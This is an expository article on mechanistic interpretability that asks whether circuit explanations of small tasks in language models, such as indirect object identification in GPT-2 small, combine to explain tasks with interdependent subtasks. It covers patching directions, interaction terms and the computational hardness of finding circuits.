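# Do mechanistic explanations of small tasks scale to complex tasks with interdependent subtasks?

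## Circuits, subtasks and how subtasks can depend on one another

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal computations. With language models, their clearest successes have been on small tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two short numbers. For several of these tasks, they have found a fairly small set of internal parts that produces most of the model's behavior, and have described what many of those parts do. Most of the tasks people want explained are larger. Solving a word problem or operating a web browser takes many steps, and those steps may use the same parts of the network, pass results to one another, or change one another's effect. Researchers don't yet know whether explanations of the individual steps can be combined to explain the whole task.

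*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a major concern that analysing toy tasks might not lead to a better understanding of networks in general. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use the term "streetlight interpretability" for researchers' deliberate choice of tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes the method look easier to apply than it would be on an arbitrary task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

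### Components and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP block, or a single neuron in an MLP block. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total.

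Components communicate through the residual stream. This is a list of numbers at each position, which starts as a representation of the token and to which every component adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

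Here $h_0$ is the starting representation and $h'_k$ is the stream after the attention heads of layer $k$ have written to it. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. At the end, the model turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

The components' outputs are added together, but each term in the sum is a nonlinear function of everything the earlier components wrote. Removing one component therefore deletes its own term and also alters the later ones, so researchers can't assume that each component is a separate contribution they could study alone. They have to measure how much the later terms change.

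The usual metric is the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it because it is almost a linear function of the residual stream, so the direct contributions of components add up. Probability is less suitable because, by their account, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

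### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means disabling it and observing how the network's output changes. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the usual level of a signal. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps whatever is constant across the prompts and removes what varies.

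Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) on one prompt with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its saved value, and measures how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so patching identifies the components that process which landmark it is. It does not detect components that are unaffected by the change of landmark, even if they are essential to the model's output.

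Patching can go in two directions. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the model needs that component. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether restoring that component is enough. The two tests can give different results, depending on how components combine. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if A and B are both intact, like an AND gate. Noising either A or B breaks the output, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, like an OR gate, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one has no effect because the other is still intact. A researcher who patches one component at a time, in one direction, can therefore miss real parts of the mechanism, and which parts they miss depends on how the components combine.

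### The circuit for indirect object identification

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. The task is a human idea, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that researchers represent it with a dataset of prompts and correct answers rather than a formal specification. The corrupted prompts also help define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB* that if these prompts replace one name with a random name, the resulting circuit is one for preferring the right name to a random one.

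*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit, which performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56 over all prompts.

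A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for heads that influenced the ones they had already found. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position of the next word |
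| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record where it stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | Record the same position by another route, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that record to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
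| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are disabled |

Three of the seven roles form a chain of small subtasks, in which duplicate detection feeds inhibition, which feeds copying. Wang and colleagues checked one of these links by giving the duplicate token and induction heads a false position for "John". This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as tampering with the S-inhibition heads themselves.

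The backup heads matter most here. Wang and colleagues noticed that each kind of head came in several copies, so they disabled all three name movers at once to check that they had missed none. Although these heads write the answer, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. The backup heads, which had little effect in the intact model, had started copying the name. The MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit, showed a similar pattern. Disabling any one block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these later blocks together left the model unable to do the task. Researchers now call this tendency of other components to take over self-repair, and later experiments have measured how much of the loss it offsets.

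How would one know whether 26 heads are the right 26? The standard test is faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit running with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with all its components ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit reaches the same logit difference as the model; 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated network. Scores above 1 and below 0 are possible. Wang and colleagues used a plainer version, the gap between model and circuit, which came to 0.46 out of 3.56. On that measure the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

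A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still be incomplete. A stripped-down circuit with no backup or negative heads, and with only two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, had a gap of only 0.1. By this measure it did at least as well as the full circuit, with half the heads. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they disabled the same subset of heads in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small discrepancies, but a search for bad cases found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore matched the intact model but not the model with certain heads missing together. Scores also depend on how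 the heads are ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation method often lead to significantly different results.

### Four senses in which subtasks can be "correlated"

Suppose a baker made 24 rolls and sold 9 before noon, and her shop is 6 years old. How many rolls are left? A person would read the problem, select the relevant quantities (24 and 9), choose subtraction and calculate 15. These are four subtasks in the sense of abilities that the task appears to require. Whether a model has a matching internal step for each is an empirical question, and the early evidence is mixed. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) sorted the steps of a multi-step reasoning task into three types (decision-making, copying and induction) and identified attention heads for each type in Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 heads,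 but the identified heads showed no obvious mapping onto the steps.

When people say that subtasks are correlated they may mean any of four things, which call for different experiments.

One way subtasks can depend on one another is by occurring together in the data. If every problem in a dataset that contains an irrelevant number also calls for subtraction, a researcher looking for the circuit that ignores irrelevant numbers will also pick up the parts that subtract, even if nothing inside the model connects the two. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this problem by deliberately mixing two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, arithmetic and entity binding (keeping track of which object is in which box). The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit 0.12 on arithmetic, so neither explained the other task. A single circuit found on a half-and-half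 mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task separately. A researcher who did not know the tasks were mixed might have taken this circuit for a single mechanism.

Subtasks can also share components. In the baker's problem, the same head might carry numbers to the end of the prompt for both selection and calculation, and disabling it would then damage two abilities that do not otherwise depend on each other. In the mixed circuit of Rai and colleagues, 28% of the connections belonged to both tasks' own circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, across six tasks, ablating the heads and MLP blocks of one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. With circuits made of single neurons, performance on a task fell far more when its own circuit was ablated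 than when another task's was. Some of the sharing therefore comes from using coarse units, since two subtasks may use the same MLP block without using the same neurons in it.

A third possibility is that one subtask depends on another's output. Calculation uses the numbers that selection provides, so if those are wrongly 24 and 6, a correct subtraction gives 18. A correct explanation of the calculation circuit alone would not account for this wrong answer. Ordinary patching is poor at tracing such links. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that it cannot distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which sends the patched signal to only one chosen component.

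Finally, parts can interact, so that the effect of one depends on the state of another. A model might choose subtraction because of the word "sold" and, separately, because of the word "left". Either cue is enough to produce the right operation, so disabling only one shows little. This is the OR gate again, and the name movers and their backups are a real example. Selecting the numbers and choosing the operation interact like an AND gate, because the model needs to get both right to reach the correct answer.

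Only interaction means, by definition, that separately measured effects don't sum to the combined effect. Interaction often arises when one subtask feeds another, and may arise when subtasks share components, but the effects can still add in either case.

### Measuring an interaction

Measuring how two parts interact requires four tests: one with both parts intact, one with each part disabled alone, and one with both disabled. In an invented example, a model solves 90% of a set of word problems. Part A consists of the components that respond to the verb ("sold"), and part B consists of those that respond to the wording of the question ("left").

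| Invented accuracies | B intact | B disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 90% | 75% |
| A disabled | 70% | 30% |

Disabling A costs 20 points and disabling B costs 15. If the effects were additive, disabling both would cost 35. It costs 60. Writing $\Delta$ for a loss, the interaction is

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B = 60 - 20 - 15 = 25$$

The same 25-point difference appears when measuring B's contribution. Disabling B lowers performance by 15 points when A is intact and by 40 when A is disabled. A report that "B contributes 15 points" would be accurate for the intact model but far too low for the model with A disabled. The interaction can also be negative. If A feeds B and the answer depends on both, disabling either one might lower performance by 60 points, and disabling both would lower it by the same 60. Then $I = -60$, because adding the separate effects counts the same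 loss twice.

Some interactions are small, including one in the IOI circuit. Its S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals about "John", one for the name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues inverted each signal separately and then both together. The baseline logit difference was 3.55. Inverting the position signal lowered it by 4.54, inverting the name signal by 1.78, and inverting both by 6.71. The separate losses sum to 6.32, so the interaction is 0.39, or about 6% of the joint effect. The effects of these two signals are therefore nearly additive, but those of the name movers and their backups, in the same 26-head circuit, clearly are not. Nothing in the transformer's design shows in advance which pairs will be nearly additive.

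Whether A and B appear to interact can depend on the measure. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and A and B each contribute 2 of them. Disabling either leaves the answer ahead by 1, and disabling both puts it behind by 1. The effects add exactly in logits, but accuracy falls only when the lead drops below zero, so neither ablation alone changes it and both together reduce it to zero. Some reported interactions may come from thresholds like this one, and an interaction in accuracy is stronger evidence about the mechanism when it also appears in the logit difference.

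The number of effects and interactions to track grows quickly with the number of subtasks. Four subtasks have four separate effects, plus six possible interactions between pairs, four among triples and one among all four.

### The open question

Suppose researchers have found and validated a circuit for each of several subtasks, each on its own dataset. Can they use those circuits to predict how the model will behave on a task that requires all the subtasks, including what happens when several components fail together? If so, interpretability could proceed one small task at a time. Otherwise, the combinations need study of their own, although a few interactions of moderate size could be treated as corrections. Testing the parts separately does not answer this question. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) includes a similar criticism of an analysis by Brinkmann and colleagues of a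 small transformer trained to find paths through trees. The analysis tested individual submechanisms causally, but according to the criticism, it would have been more convincing with a causal test of the whole mechanism.

Whether the methods work on larger models is a separate question, and to a fair extent they do. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that existing techniques worked on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, though only on the narrow task of picking the right letter in a multiple-choice question. Testing a large model on a small task does not show whether the methods can explain how subtasks combine. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found similar stability across model sizes, but cautions that more complex tasks may well show different trends, because small models cannot solve them and they allow a larger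 range of solutions.

Whether effects are additive is also a separate question from whether single units are readable. Many neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, and much recent research looks for better units, often directions in activation space that each match one concept. Barez and colleagues survey that work at length. Better units would make circuits easier to describe and might reduce the apparent sharing between tasks, but they would not make effects additive. In the invented example, A and B both have a clear meaning, yet there is still an interaction of 25 points between them. Two groups of heads that nobody can label might also have effects that simply add.

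## Mathematical results on when separate effects add up

### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described a general condition under which people can study the parts of a complex system one at a time. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm after several hours, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building.

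For the first few hours, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over days, the rooms affect one another, but only through their overall temperatures, so one temperature per room is enough to describe the building. Simon wrote such a system as a matrix in which the entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of temperature difference. With the cubicles listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every other entry is zero or smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$. Fewer systems meet this condition if $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller.

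Very few conceivable systems have this property, but Simon thought it was common in nature because complex things evolve much faster from stable smaller parts. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other has to start again after every interruption. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. It is unclear whether this argument applies to neural networks, because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights together and doesn't need to finish one part before starting another.

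Researchers could build a similar matrix for a transformer, grouping the heads by subtask and using each entry to record the interaction between two heads. If the entries for heads in different subtasks were small, researchers could explain each subtask separately and treat these interactions as corrections. Filling in the matrix requires a precise definition of an interaction between parts of a network.

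### What the two directions of patching measure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that noising a component and denoising it measure different quantities, which differ by an interaction. When a researcher patches any component $M$, the residual stream still carries the outputs of earlier components past it, and the other heads in its layer also write to the stream. The paper calls all of these contributions the bypass. Later layers receive the sum of $M$'s output and the bypass.

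$M$ and the bypass can each be clean (1) or corrupted (0), which gives four runs. In the table, $Y$ is the logit difference. Its first index is the state of the bypass and its second is the state of $M$.

| | $M$ clean | $M$ corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | $Y_{11}$, the ordinary clean run | $Y_{10}$, noising $M$ |
| Bypass corrupted | $Y_{01}$, denoising $M$ | $Y_{00}$, the ordinary corrupted run |

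The noising effect is $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$, and the denoising effect is $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction term:

$$\mathrm{INT} = (Y_{11} - Y_{10}) - (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

Therefore the noising effect exactly equals the denoising effect plus INT. Denoising gives a pure effect, because clean information can reach the output only through $M$. Noising also includes INT, which measures how much the effect of $M$ depends on what the bypass carries. Most circuit studies use noising, so their importance scores include INT even when the studies don't measure it separately.

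Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for the IOI task. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but had new names, none repeated. The table lists the average effects for five heads, with their ranks among all 144 heads in parentheses.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
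| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

A name mover's clean output already contains the right name, so restoring it helps a lot even when everything around it is corrupted. Removing one name mover from a clean run does less harm because the rest of the model offsets most of the loss, and more than all of it for layer 9, head 6. The induction head shows the opposite pattern. Its record of where "John" appeared is almost useless without the other heads it works with, but removing the head from a clean run does a lot of harm.

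Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the top 26 by denoising include only one of them. But the four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, and between 15th and 128th by noising. The denoising effects also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the average size of the effect for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

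### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A simple example with binary outputs shows where the sign of INT comes from. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate sums its inputs. They built each gate in a one-layer transformer with two heads, whose combined output $x$ passes through $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The AND gate is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the OR gate is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and the ADDER gate is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The example assumes that each head outputs 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

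| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both heads clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output with one head clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with neither head clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising one head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of denoising one head | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| INT (noising minus denoising) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pair interaction (joint loss minus separate losses) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

As before, noising one head at a time misses the OR gate and denoising misses the AND gate, but either one finds the ADDER gate. The last two rows have opposite signs because they describe the same dependence from different starting points. For an AND gate, INT is positive because one head has more effect when the other is clean, while the pair interaction $I$ is negative because the two separate losses overlap.

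Many automated methods remove connections one by one and never put them back. With noising, such a method removes one input of an OR gate because the output doesn't change, then keeps the other because removing it now would change the output. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness therefore contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. This explains how a stripped-down IOI circuit could do so well on faithfulness with no backup heads.

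Chen and colleagues combine the two directions by looking for a circuit $C$, within a limit on its size, that minimises

$$D\big(p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_{\text{model}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x})\,\|\,p_C(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted one, $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the corresponding outputs, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the first term, the circuit's connections stay clean while all the others are corrupted, and the output should match the clean run. The second term reverses this: the circuit's connections are corrupted while all the others stay clean, and the output should match the corrupted run. A circuit that leaves out one input of an OR gate does badly on the second term because the missing input is clean, which is enough to restore the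 right answer.

They also use noising and denoising to sort connections by type. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches have to return about the same number of connections, or the method will misclassify some ADDER connections as AND or OR.

On three small tasks in GPT-2 small, removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit had captured more of the backups. Combined circuits also varied less between runs. With one discovery method and IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, two runs disagreed on about 510 fewer connections on average when the directions were combined. But the combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues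 acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

In the IOI circuit, they found that AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. For example, an induction head needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads, whereas any of several induction heads could supply an S-inhibition head. If this pattern were general, noising would detect most dependence between different subtasks, and the redundancy it misses would mostly lie within a subtask. So far the evidence comes from one discovery method applied to one task in a small model.

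### When the interaction term is small

INT depends on the shape of the computation that follows the patched component. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the logit difference as a function of the residual stream $z$ that $M$ writes to. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean moves the output of $M$ by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$, so the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \Psi(z_0 + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z_0 + \delta_M) - \Psi(z_0 + \delta_B) + \Psi(z_0)$$

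Here $z_0$ is the stream in the corrupted run. As a one-dimensional example, let $z_0 = 0$, $\delta_M = 1$ and $\delta_B = 2$. If $\Psi(z) = 3z$, then INT is $9 - 3 - 6 + 0 = 0$. If $\Psi(z) = z^2$, it is $9 - 1 - 4 + 0 = 4$. The results differ because a step of 1 changes $3z$ by the same amount wherever it starts, but changes $z^2$ more after the bypass has moved the stream.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into a general formula. Let $z(s,t) = z_0 + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B$, with $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1. INT is the change in the effect of $s$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, so applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once for each variable gives

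$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 \Psi(z(s,t))}{\partial s\,\partial t}\; ds\, dt$$

By the chain rule, the quantity inside the integral is $\delta_M \cdot H\delta_B$, where the matrix $H(z)$ contains the second derivatives of $\Psi$ at the point $z$, which measure its curvature there. Replacing the curvature with its maximum over the parallelogram $P$ gives an upper limit:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|H(z)\|$$

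The interaction is therefore small if the change of prompt barely moves the component or the bypass, and zero if it doesn't move one of them at all. The interaction is also small if the later layers are nearly linear over the relevant range. Even when $\Psi$ is strongly curved, the interaction is zero if the two effects are additive everywhere on the parallelogram. For example, if $\Psi = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and $M$ moves only $z_1$ while the bypass moves only $z_2$, then neither changes the effect of the other.

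The choice of prompts matters a lot in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. In one of their tasks, Greater-Than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task | Change from clean to corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
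|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | All names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | All names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

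The practical problem is probably smaller than the lowest figures suggest, because most heads have little effect on any given task and the ranking of heads with almost no effect is partly noise. Still, the IOI results show large disagreements about heads that clearly matter.

Always choosing similar prompts does not solve the problem either. When the two IOI prompts differ only by a swap of names, both contain a repeated name, so the components that detect repetition change less. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising. The interaction is smaller partly because the comparison no longer tests repetition detection.

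Test models can also make additivity look more common than it is. Researchers often test circuit discovery methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, because the correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs in 99 of 129 compiled programs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. A method could therefore do well on these programs without being able to handle interactions.

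Similar results hold when researchers edit a model's weights instead of its activations. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives an exact formula for the interaction between an attention head and the MLP block in the same layer. The interaction is zero if only the MLP block is ablated, because the block comes after the head and can't affect it. Ablating the head changes the MLP block's input, so the interaction is usually not zero. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, predictions that ignored these interactions were less accurate when the interactions were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 ablations. The first 14 ablations seemed to show a clear threshold below which the interactions could safely be ignored, but the threshold did not hold for the other 25.

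*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) extends the analysis to components in different layers. The interaction is again a double integral of second derivatives, but its size has no useful limit across many layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, three of five IOI examples had a measurable interaction.

### Expanding a joint effect

INT describes how one component interacts with everything around it. Researchers usually ablate many components together, and then the components also interact with one another. Let $L_i$ be the loss from noising component $i$ and $L_{ij}$ the loss from noising $i$ and $j$ together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the loss from noising any set $S$ is

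$$L_S = \sum_i L_i + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij} + \sum_{i<j<k} I_{ijk} + \cdots$$

Here $I_{ij} = L_{ij} - L_i - L_j$ is the familiar interaction between two parts. The term for three components is

$$I_{ijk} = L_{ijk} - L_{ij} - L_{ik} - L_{jk} + L_i + L_j + L_k$$

and so on up to a term for the whole set. The equation holds for any model, because each term contains whatever the smaller ones leave unexplained. It provides no reason to expect the later terms to be small. Suppose that any one of three heads is enough to produce the right answer. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so all the separate losses and all the pair interactions are zero. Removing all three loses the answer, and the entire loss appears in the triple term.

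In the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP block 1 in GPT-2 small (counting from 0) lowered the score for later years, relative to earlier ones, by 0.374. Ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The separate losses sum to 0.891, so the interaction, which is the joint loss minus that sum, is 0.216, about a fifth of the joint loss. Hanna and colleagues, who discovered this circuit, had described the early blocks as mostly a chain in which each relies on the ones before it. In a pure chain, every pair interaction would be negative, because removing an early block already removes part of what a later one contributes. Four of the six pairs among the first four blocks did have negative interactions. The positive interactions, between blocks 1 and 2 and between blocks 2 and 3, suggest that block 2 partly duplicates what both neighbouring blocks do.

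The published measurements for the IOI circuit allow a larger check. Ablating all 26 heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while their separate noising effects sum to 5.66. This 19% error is small only because large interactions cancel. The 36 interactions between S-inhibition heads and the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are all negative and sum to −3.49. The eight between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are all positive and sum to 2.62. From the totals alone, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the heads were nearly independent.

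These numbers also show that sorting the IOI heads by role does not produce a nearly decomposable system. The interaction between the strongest S-inhibition head and the strongest induction head is −0.503, compared with separate effects of 1.214 and 1.082. Removing either head therefore reduces the other's effect by more than 40%, which is too large an interaction to meet Simon's condition that entries between groups be small.

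The heads outside the circuit also interact strongly with it. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name when it isn't. The three gates do not cover this case, because restoring an input to an AND, OR or ADDER gate never lowers its output.

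Some of the backup heads also behave differently from what their individual scores suggest. Four of them act like name movers and have a negative INT, as expected of an OR gate. But three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup head, which attends to "John" as well as "Mary" and has an INT close to zero, had six times as much effect without the name movers (0.31 instead of 0.05). INT adds up a head's relationships with the entire model, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues could identify a head's particular partners only by ablating heads together.

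### How many interactions there are

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Measuring every pair takes about 10,400 ablation runs per prompt, which is feasible. Measuring every triple takes nearly 500,000. The 1,024 heads of Llama-2 7B form 523,776 pairs and over 178 million triples, not counting combinations that include its MLP blocks or neurons.

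Tiny terms can matter when there are this many. If the 10,296 pair interactions in GPT-2 small averaged 0.001, they would sum to more than 10, nearly three times the loss from ablating every head in the IOI experiment. Researchers therefore can't discard small interactions without knowing whether they cancel.

Grouping the heads reduces the number of combinations to test. The seven groups in the IOI circuit have only 21 pairs and 128 subsets, so a researcher could ablate every combination. This would capture interactions among any number of groups, but it treats each group as a single part. It also requires knowing the right groups, which took detailed manual work for the IOI circuit. Some newer methods search for the important interactions without testing every combination.

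### The computational complexity of finding circuits

No algorithm can probably always avoid the long search, according to *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). The paper studies several versions of the problem in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons. In one version, the algorithm receives a network, an input and a size limit, and must find a set of neurons within that limit that produces the network's output for that input on its own. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete. No one knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

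Requiring the circuit to match the network on all possible inputs makes the problem even harder. Finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch to change the output is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and under standard assumptions several kinds of efficient approximation are also impossible. Because transformers contain MLP blocks, these results also apply to the search for neuron-level circuits in language models.

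One version closely matches the problem of backup components. The task is to determine whether the network's output would stay the same after ablating any $k$ neurons from a given set. This is intractable in general, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that it becomes manageable when the set is small. Researchers may therefore be able to test a short list of suspected parts exhaustively, even in a large network.

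Some easier searches can also be done in polynomial time, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This kind of circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it, but may contain others that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods which delete one component at a time are good at this easier search. That would explain why they often find useful circuits, and why those circuits contain unnecessary parts and vary between runs.

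These theorems concern worst cases, so they do not show that trained language models are hard to explain. A problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its cases are hard. Researchers prove hardness by constructing networks that encode other hard problems, and trained networks may look nothing like these. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, yet existing programs solve many practical cases reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues used worst-case analysis because too little is known about trained networks to justify assumptions about their structure. They accept that this structure may make circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. This evidence is indirect, because a method that tests components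 in only one direction can also return inconsistent circuits for a simple OR gate, which a search in both directions would find easily.

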